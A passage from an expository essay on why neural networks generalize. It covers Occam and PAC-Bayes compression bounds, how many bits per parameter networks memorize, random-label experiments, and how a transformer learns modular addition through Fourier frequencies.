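The formula also covers programs of different lengths, as long as no program is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^(−L) for such programs add up to at most 1, so we can assign each program a share 2^(−L) of the total risk δ. The programming language has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole table of training answers.

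### The bound for addition modulo 113

With 3,830 training pairs and δ = 0.05, the bound depends on length as follows:

| Program that fits the training pairs | Length in bits | Bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 104 | 0.02 |
| Some 500-bit program | 500 | 0.09 |
| Some 2,000-bit program | 2,000 | 0.36 |
| Table of the training answers | 26,100 | 4.7 |

These error rates are over all 12,769 pairs. A program that fits the training pairs makes all its mistakes on the other 70%, so an overall error rate of 9% means an error rate of about 13% on the unseen pairs.

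The table's bound of 4.7 is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. There are 113³⁸³⁰ possible tables of this size, and one of them fits the training data whatever the answers are, so the fit is no evidence about anything beyond that data. There are far fewer 500-bit programs, and one of them would fit 3,830 arbitrary answers only by an extraordinary coincidence.

More data don't help the table, since every new example adds a row. With K equally likely answers, each row takes log₂ K bits, which adds ln K to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the bound never falls below ln K. Random guessing has an error rate of (K − 1)/K, which is never more than ln K, so the bound never guarantees anything better than guessing. For yes-or-no questions, the bound is at least 0.69, while guessing has an error rate of 0.5. A program of fixed length does benefit from more data, because its bound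 shrinks in proportion to 1/m. To get a bound below 1, a program must be shorter than about 1.44 bits per example.

Harwood showed that tables have a minimum length, so a short enough program can't be a table of the answers it gets right. The Occam bound implies that such a program will probably also be right about untested inputs.

### Few candidates, not simple ones

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) argues that the proof that simple rules generalize depends only on how few short programs there are, not on their simplicity. Suppose we number all possible rules and consider only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long and complicated, but there are so few of them that if one fits the data, it will probably generalize.

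This limits the bound's use against the table objection. Suppose someone writes out 1,000 tables before seeing any data, each with an answer for all 12,769 pairs. Each table is 87,000 bits long, but naming one of the 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. If one of them fits all 3,830 training pairs, the bound on its error rate is (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/3,830, or about 0.3%. The Occam bound can therefore support a table that someone prepared in advance, as Block's programmers did, but it gives no support to a table filled in from the training data.

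### Extending the argument to networks

A network's parameters are real numbers, and writing one down exactly can take infinitely many digits. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by describing a range of good parameter settings instead of a single one. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

The prior, P, is a probability distribution over parameter settings that the investigator chooses before seeing the data. The posterior, Q, is a distribution chosen afterwards, usually a cloud of settings around the trained network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

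KL(Q‖P) = the average, over settings drawn from Q, of ln(Q/P)

A standard form of the bound, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, attribute to David McAllester, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) )

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. The posterior doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. The bound holds even if the prior is inaccurate, though a poor prior makes it weaker.

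Suppose a network has one parameter, with a uniform prior from −1 to 1. If the network works only when the parameter lies in a particular interval of width 0.01, the divergence is ln(2/0.01), or 5.3 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If any value in an interval of width 0.5 works, the divergence is ln 4, or 1.4 nats. If the parameter has no effect, the posterior Q can equal the prior P, and the divergence is zero. A network with millions of parameters can therefore have a short description in this sense if most of them don't need precise values.

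The Occam bound's measure of length is a special case of the KL divergence between Q and P. If Q puts all its probability on a single program of L bits, and P gives that program a probability of 2^(−L), the KL divergence is L ln 2.

The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts (instructions for a language model) that uninformative priors can make bounds vacuous. If every sequence is equally likely, a prompt of 20 words or word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 216 nats to encode. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty √((216 + 3)/200) is above 1. A prior that favours ordinary English might reduce the encoding to 60 nats and the penalty to 0.56.

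### Bounds for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first useful bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their networks learned to distinguish images of the digits 0–4 from images of 5–9, using 55,000 images from the standard MNIST collection. They trained each network normally, then adjusted random noise around its parameters to make the bound as small as possible. The bounds on the noisy networks' error rates ranged from 16% to 22%, while the measured error rates were about 3%.

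For one network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. A table of the training labels would need 55,000 bits, one for each image. Training a network of the same design on random labels raised the divergence to 201,131 nats and the bound to 1.35.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used ordinary compression software. They removed most of a network's parameters, rounded the rest to a few values and allowed for noise that the network could tolerate. Lotfi and colleagues instead trained networks in a compact form from the start. They started from random parameters and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converted into changes to all the parameters. The matrix can be rebuilt from a random seed, so the network's description needs only the short list.

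The table below compares the resulting sizes with the size of a table of training labels, assuming all labels are equally common. ImageNet contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Work and task | Error bound | Error of guessing | Size of network description | Size of label table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, ten digits | 46% | 90% | 6.4 KB | 25 KB |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ten digits | 11.6% | 90% | 0.4 KB | 25 KB |
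| Zhou and colleagues, ImageNet | 96.5% | 99.9% | 358 KB | 1,500 KB |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ImageNet | about 94% | 99.9% | 46 KB | 1,500 KB |

All four descriptions are much shorter than the label table, so none of these networks can be storing its training labels one by one. The ImageNet guarantees are still weak. The network that Zhou and colleagues compressed got 65% of its training images right, but their bound guarantees only 3.5% accuracy on new ones.

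Lotfi and colleagues also obtained much lower bounds, such as 1.4% for digits and 40.9% for ImageNet, by training the prior on part of the data. They argue that these bounds explain little, because they leave out anything the network learned during the prior's training. If all the learning happens in the prior, the bound becomes an ordinary test on held-out data.

### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. For example, a model that gave that token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits.

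In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as one example. They trained a highly compressed version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and proved that its average loss on new documents was at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. They also proved that its top choice for the next token was wrong at most 96.41% of the time. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

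In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens rather than documents as data points. A collection of text has far more tokens than documents, so this allowed much longer model descriptions and gave useful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text. They also found that compression damaged a model's recall of memorized facts faster than its ability to recognize patterns.

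However, the token-level guarantee covers only contexts from the training data, with the next token drawn afresh. This is a meaningful test after a phrase like "The weather today is", which has many possible continuations, because a table that stored only the one in the training data would do badly. But after "100 + 50 modulo 113 is", the next token is always 37, so a table containing that line would pass. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to new contexts, but argue that it is still informative because the next token is usually uncertain. They also found that an estimate of the loss the guarantee covers closely tracked the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

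Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened this kind of bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, they estimate that the loss can exceed the training loss of about 2 nats per token by at most about 1.8. Guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats per token.

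At that ratio, the model's description takes only 0.15 bits per training token. Storing each token would take 15.6 bits uncompressed, or about 2.9 bits if compressed using a good language model's predictions. A model of this size could therefore store at most about 5% of its training text, even if it stored nothing else.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest descriptions so far, by recording how to train a model. A "student" model generates numbered samples of text from a known random seed. A "teacher" model, which learns from real text, selects one, and the student trains on it. The description records only the number of each selected sample, so anyone with the starting model and the seed can rebuild the student. Each selection takes very few bits when the two models nearly agree.

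This brought the description down to about 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss and had tighter bounds. The bounds apply to the student, not the teacher. When Qiu and colleagues trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the training loss kept falling, but the description grew fast enough to make the bound worse after about one pass through the data. We would expect this if the extra passes mostly added memorized details.

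### An empty bound does not prove failure

The Occam bound is an upper limit on the error rate, so a model with a high bound can still have a low error rate. In Lotfi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, an uncompressed GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 10.53 for the compressed version. But the uncompressed version's bound was 70.76, higher than the compressed version's and far worse than guessing, because it had so many parameters to describe.

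A bound can also be high just because nobody has found a short description. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every program, so a compressor gives only an upper limit on length. A network with 100,000 parameters stored at 32 bits each would have a bound of about 580 on the addition task, even if it added perfectly. So although the table fails on unseen pairs because it has no rows for them, its bound of 4.7 does not prove that it fails.

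### What changes when the system acts

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* stresses that the classical results assume noise-free examples drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent violates the sampling assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. Suppose an agent learns to drive from recordings of a human driver and makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations like the recorded ones. If the mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. After that, it may be in a situation the recordings never covered, where the 1% figure no longer applies.

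In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) partly solve this problem by treating a whole attempt at a task as one example. The starting prompts are drawn independently. If the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way, everything that follows depends only on the prompt, the model and some random numbers. In one of their tasks, a language model could query a database for up to five turns before answering.

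The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and restricted the changes from reinforcement learning to a very short list of numbers. Across four kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, the bound guaranteed accuracy 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the trained model's measured accuracy. But the bound counts only the changes and takes the original model as given, so a lookup table already stored in that model would not lengthen the description.

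Zhu and colleagues note that their guarantee fails if the tasks in use differ from those in training. One can bound the error on the new tasks directly from labelled examples of them, without needing a short description. If no such examples are available, compression gives no guarantee.

An Occam bound also gives only limited support to the necessity theorems. Richens and colleagues require an agent to do well on every goal up to a certain depth, whereas the bound limits the average failure rate on goals like those in training. An agent could fail at every goal of some rare kind and still have a low average failure rate. Few training sets would contain goals like the ones Richens and colleagues use to recover transition probabilities, such as getting through a door at most 24 times in 50 attempts.

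### From low error back to a short description

The Occam bound lets us infer low error on new inputs from a short description. The reverse inference is weaker, and Lotfi and colleagues write in their 2022 paper that they "make no claims about the reverse direction". For example, a program that adds perfectly but also stores a million random answers to questions nobody asks would make no test errors, even though it has no short description.

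Low test error supports the conclusion that the correct answers have a short description, at least for the kind of inputs in the test. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that if the answers had no regularities, a learner would do no better than guessing on average. Zhou and colleagues proved a related limit on compressing networks that overfit, meaning that they do much better on training data than on new data. On average, no code can make the descriptions of such networks shorter than a certain length, because the networks must contain information about which examples they trained on.

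*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthens a partial converse that Board and Pitt proved in 1990. The converse applies to families of rules in which adding a list of exceptions to a rule produces another rule in the family. If such a family is learnable in Valiant's sense, some algorithm can learn it by finding short descriptions.

A short description of the data can include some memorized answers as well as a rule. If a program gets 38 of the 3,830 training pairs wrong, about 1%, a small lookup table of those pairs and their correct answers takes about 780 bits. The program and this table together fit all the data and can still be much shorter than the full 26,100-bit table.

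The rule also doesn't have to be a world model. For an agent, the bound concerns the length of its policy, and a short policy like following the left wall of a maze involves no prediction. Even when the task is prediction, as *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* points out, a model known to be wrong can generalize better than the correct one if the correct one is too complex to fit to the available data.

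The inference is stronger when the input includes an action and the output must be the next state, as in addition modulo 113 viewed as movement around a ring. A low Occam bound then guarantees that the program correctly predicts the result of most moves, although it doesn't show how the program does so.

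## How much a neural network can memorize

The Occam bound gives no assurance that a table of the training answers will work on new inputs, but it doesn't prevent a network from becoming such a table. Most networks have far more parameters than a short rule would need, and gradient descent could use them to store each answer separately. The conventional explanation of why networks do well on test data is that their design or a penalty such as weight decay prevents this memorization.

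### Labels with no pattern

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that explanation by removing the pattern from the data. They gave a random category to every photograph in CIFAR10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. They then trained ordinary networks on the relabeled photographs, with the same settings as for the true labels. They did the same with ImageNet. Nothing about a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can get it right only by storing it.

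The results below are for training without weight decay or similar measures. Inception and AlexNet are network designs for recognizing images.

| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
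| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.2% | 0.1% | 59.8% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could even fit labels for pictures of pure noise.

These results overturned the conventional explanation. The same network, trained in the same way, gets 86% of new photographs right after training on real labels and does no better than guessing after training on random ones, so its design and size can't account for the difference. Learning theorists had often relied on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best function in a family can match random yes-or-no labels. If the value is low, a good fit to real labels is unlikely to be luck. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks, which makes the resulting bound on error uninformative. Bounds that depend on the trained network avoid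 this problem, as Dziugaite and Roy's did.

Regularization doesn't explain the difference either. Without weight decay and random cropping of the images, the small Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. An ImageNet network trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, still fitted 91% of the random labels. Weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting random labels, so its effect depends on the network.

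A network that fits random labels is not necessarily a pure lookup table. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were trained on random labels and then on new photographs. The earlier training sometimes helped with the later training, even when the new photographs had their true labels, so those networks had learned something about images in general. In other cases it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

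### Patterns before noise

A network that can store a lookup table doesn't necessarily do so. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, reasoned that all examples should be about equally hard for a system that stores answers one by one. They trained a network from 100 different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples right. With real images, it got many examples right nearly every time and many others wrong nearly every time. With images of random noise, success rates differed between examples no more than chance would produce.

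Larger datasets also slowed training much more when they contained noise. This makes sense if the network has to store each noisy example separately, whereas a new real example often fits a pattern it has already learned.

Arpit and colleagues then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. The networks' accuracy on held-out images peaked before they had fitted most of the training labels and fell as they fitted the rest, because they learned the patterns before the noise. Dropout made random labels harder to fit but barely affected accuracy on real data.

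Networks can also memorize their training data before they learn the general rule. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 fitted their training pairs long before they could add pairs they hadn't seen. Simple visual patterns are apparently easier for gradient descent to find early than modular addition is.

### How many parameters are enough

Theorists have asked since at least the 1980s how large a network must be to fit any N examples. Baum proved in 1988 that a single hidden layer of N/d units can give any yes-or-no labels to N points with d coordinates each, unless the points line up in special ways. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) recounts this result. For 50,000 points with 3,072 coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR10 image, 17 units are enough. However, each unit has a weight for every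 coordinate, so the network has about as many weights as there are points.

Zhang and colleagues gave a construction with 2N + d weights that is close to writing a table into a network. It uses units that output zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line above it:

1. Give every example a position on a line, with no two in the same place. This takes d weights.
2. Place one unit's threshold just below each example. The lowest example then activates only the first unit, the next activates the first two, and so on.
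3. Set the units' output weights in the same order. Each new weight corrects the next example's answer without changing the earlier ones.

For CIFAR10, this comes to about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as in any CIFAR10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained.

*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) showed that a network with two hidden layers needs far fewer units to memorize N examples. About 2√N units in each layer are enough, or 2,000 for a million examples, and the paper proved that the number can't grow more slowly than √N at this depth. The network still has more than 4N connections.

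Vardi and colleagues also reduced the number of parameters to about √N for points that aren't too close together. They split the points into roughly √N groups and pack the labels for each group into the digits of one parameter. Later layers extract the digits one at a time. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, a million yes-or-no labels would take 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each.

The total number of bits therefore stays about the same. Vardi and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable, because there are 2ᴺ ways to label N points and a network with fewer than N bits can't produce them all. Real parameters usually have 16 or 32 bits, which rules out packing labels so densely. These theorems show only that suitable parameter settings exist. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find settings as compact as theirs.

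### Measuring capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information models trained by gradient descent store in practice. A model may predict ordinary text well either because it has stored the text or because it has learned English, so they trained language models on random strings, none of which helps to predict another. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704.

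If a model gives a string the probability p, a compression program can use the model to store the string in −log₂ p bits. The number of bits the model has memorized is therefore

704 − (−log₂ p)

A model that has learned nothing assigns each string a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, so the formula gives zero bits memorized. If a model assigns a training string a probability of 1/16, identifying that string takes only 4 more bits, so the model has memorized the other 700.

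Morris and colleagues added up the memorized bits over all the training strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose, then levelled off at what they call the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits, or the content of 35,700 strings. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was roughly proportional to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

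Numerical precision made little difference. Models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the size of each parameter increased capacity by only 9%. Morris and colleagues point out that these figures are lower limits, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

They also trained models on real text after removing duplicates. A model with a small training set could often complete a training passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. A model with a large enough training set could do this no more often for training passages than for passages it had never seen, which is evidence that its successes came from generalization rather than storage.

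### Why the figures differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a lower figure, 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies, each giving six facts about a person, such as a birth date and an employer, and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store the facts as accurately as each model reproduced them. Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, while 100 exposures gave 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters from the 2-bit models to 8 bits left their capacity unchanged, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When irrelevant text made up seven eighths of the training data, a model with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored only a twentieth as much information about those facts as it did without the irrelevant text.

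Training time matters for random strings too. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated Morris and colleagues' measurement using a small pretrained model. The model memorized 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. These held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on their size and position in the network.

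Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest network that could learn every item in a list of random facts, each in the form "Paris, capital of, France". For their larger datasets, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. This is lower than Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6, probably in part because Morris and colleagues also count strings that a model has only partly learned.

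Basareh and colleagues also report that the number of facts a network can store grows exponentially with its width, which seems to contradict the claim that networks store a fixed number of bits per parameter. But the network also has an embedding, a separate list of numbers, for every person, place or thing in the data, so the number of parameters grows with the data as well as the width. In the largest experiment, the facts contained about 700,000 bits and the network had only 4,617 parameters outside the embeddings. If those parameters held all the facts, each would have to store about 152 bits, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. The embeddings, which made up 99% of the parameters, must have held most of the information.

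Memorization capacity varies between networks. Most estimates for long training on random text or facts fall between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.785 in small transformers trained on random labels.

### From parameters to rows

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 8 billion parameters can hold about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations at each step and chooses between two actions. A table with one action for every possible history of 34 steps has 1.7 × 10¹⁰ one-bit rows, so it would fit in the network, but a table for histories of 35 steps would not.

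The measured capacities are lower limits, but ruling out a table requires an upper limit. The only certain one is the number of bits in the parameters themselves:

| Bits used per parameter | Total bits for 8 billion parameters | Longest histories covered, 2 possible observations | Longest histories covered, 256 possible observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 33 steps | 4 steps |
| 3.6 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 34 steps | 4 steps |
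| 32 (all of them) | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 37 steps | 4 steps |

The disagreement over capacity hardly affects the conclusion, since doubling the capacity extends the table by one step at most.

The same calculation works for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, and storing one next token for each pair would take 3.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, more than the network can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. That table would fit if the network could use all 32 bits of each parameter, but even then, a table for every sequence of three tokens would need more than 7,000 times the available space.

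A table of the training data is also too large for a network to store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token. A compressed token takes about 2.9 bits, so the model could store at most one token in 1,500. Even if it could use all 32 bits of every parameter, it could store only one in 170. It may still have memorized passages that appear many times in the data.

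For smaller tasks, capacity rarely rules out memorization. A complete table for addition modulo 113 would fit in about 24,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each, and the labels of all the ImageNet training photographs would fit in 3.5 million. In a world with a 1% chance of a surprise at each step, the table that acts perfectly in 98% of 100-step runs would need 4.6 million parameters if each action is one bit.

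Harwood's minimum length for tables can also be applied to a network, given a figure for the network's capacity. If a network has 8 billion parameters that store 3.6 bits each, a tester would need about 480 million correct answers, with all inputs and outputs different, to rule out a table that stores both inputs and outputs. If the table stores only actions, and there are five equally common ones, the tester would need 12 billion.

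Evidence from large models suggests that facts and skills use capacity differently. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked a wide range of models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Among the 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. But on standard reasoning tests, Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If models were looking up stored answers to reasoning questions, their scores should have been as closely tied to size as their factual accuracy was. This evidence against a lookup table is only indirect, because older models may have wasted much of their capacity and newer ones may have seen some of the test questions in training.

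### Memorizing and generalizing together

A network that has stored all its training answers can still do well on new inputs. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, their networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Test error rose gradually with the share of random labels and reached chance level only when all the labels were random. Statisticians call a harmless exact fit benign overfitting or benign interpolation.

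Arpit and colleagues found that when some training examples were noise, networks trained on handwritten digits needed more capacity to do well on held-out images. They suggest that a larger network can store the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the other examples.

In one example, Zhang and colleagues recognized handwritten digits with a method that stores every training image. It scores a new image by multiplying its similarity to each stored image by a weight and adding up the results. They chose the weights so that the method fits every training label exactly. Its test error was only 1.2%. The method memorizes all its data, but it isn't a lookup table, because it compares each new image with all the stored ones.

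A system built from lookup tables can generalize for a similar reason. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a deep network made entirely of lookup tables that correctly classified new images in a simplified digit task, but expresses doubt that it would work on harder tasks. In such a network, many different images can lead to the same row of a table, so they share computation.

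It is less clear why training so often finds an exact fit that generalizes, when so many other exact fits don't. In linear models whose weights start at zero, gradient descent tends to find the exact fit with the smallest weights, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. This suggests that training favours simple solutions, but smaller weights don't reliably predict better generalization. When Zhang and colleagues processed the digit images before fitting them, the size of the weights by this measure rose from 220 to 390, while the test error halved.

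Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that explanations of this kind lack a theorem to support them. Classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an individual model, measured by its small weights or short description, and no theorem shows that such a model must generalize. The Occam bound can still support expecting a particular network with a short description to generalize, because there are few such descriptions, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent should find one.

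Some memorization may be necessary. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) describes it as established that high test accuracy requires memorization. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave the best-known argument for this in 2020, based on data with many rare cases.

Suppose there are 10,000 rare bird species, and each accounts for one bird photograph in 100,000 on average. In a random collection of 100,000 photographs, about 3,700 of these species will appear exactly once, and together they will make up about 3.7% of new photographs. A learner that ignores one-off examples will probably misidentify all of those new photographs. A learner can't distinguish an odd example that shows a rare species from one that is mislabelled, but storing a mistake usually does little harm, and storing a rare species helps whenever the species appears again.

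Feldman counts an example as memorized if the learner gets it right only when that example is in the training data. This definition includes examples that also help with other cases, since one photograph of a rare bird can help the learner identify the next. A pure lookup table couldn't use the first photograph this way, because the next would not be identical. An agent with an accurate world model could also benefit from storing rare cases, just as a driver with a good map might remember one badly signposted junction.

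## Grokking: from memorized answers to an algorithm

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the delayed jump in test accuracy, in small transformers (networks that use a step called attention to combine information from different parts of the input). Each network was trained on part of the table for an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested on the remaining entries. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the table entries it was trained on.

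One network trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97 got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time to good test performance divided by the time to fit the training data, which is about 1,000 here. Most delays are shorter. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Chopra (2026) trained transformers that memorized their training data within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy after 6,500 to 21,000 steps.

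Networks take longer to generalize when they train on less of the table. For one operation, when training used 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. When Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized their training examples, even with 95% of the table, though they might have generalized with longer training.

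### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer adds modulo 113. It places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Adding numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the same point, just as adding 113 to a number leaves its remainder modulo 113 unchanged.

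The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines the two inputs using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

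The calculation is short enough to do by hand modulo 7. If a = 5 and b = 4, the sum leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart.

1. The cosine and sine for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97. For 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
2. The cosine for the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97.
3. The cosine and sine for the candidate 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, so its score is (−0.22)(−0.90) + (0.97)(0.43) = 0.62.

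The scores for all seven candidates are:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The same formulas work for all 49 pairs, so the pairs share one computation instead of having a row each.

### Why one frequency is not enough

Modulo 113, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score about 0.0015 less. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as a neighbour, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, which takes very large weights.

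Changing the frequency doesn't widen the gap. Because 113 is prime, every frequency produces the same 113 scores in a different order. With k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn.

Adding the scores from several frequencies solves the problem, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. The answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, for a total of about 0.01, while the right answer scores 2. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

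The number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough. By their formula, six frequencies chosen at random modulo 113 give the right answer's score a lead of at least 0.6 over the others, with 95% probability. Modulo 1,009, eight frequencies give a lead of at least 0.8, although the complete table has about 80 times as many rows as the table for 113. They also note that a network can add using a single frequency, but that training rarely finds this solution because the right answer's lead is so small.

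### Testing the explanation

The transformer had about 227,000 parameters. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, it could store the complete addition table twice, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it learned a rule.

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the algorithm in the network's weights and activity. The input layer represented the numbers almost entirely as waves at six frequencies, and later layers used five of them. The output layer read ten patterns of activity, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies w. The sines and cosines of w(a + b) accounted for 93–98% of the variation in these patterns.

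Such a match could be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also altered the network and measured the effect on its loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the remaining components were only adding noise. When the researchers blocked the ten patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

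Four more networks with different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, and the same interventions had the same effects. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the explanation correctly predicts which changes will break the network.

The finished network still contains lookup tables. Its input layer has a separate row of values for each number, and Nanda and colleagues also describe part of the attention step as a lookup table. But these tables have one row for each of the 113 numbers rather than each of the 12,769 pairs. The rest of the computation is the same for every pair, as in the program that squares a number's last digit.

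### Three phases of training

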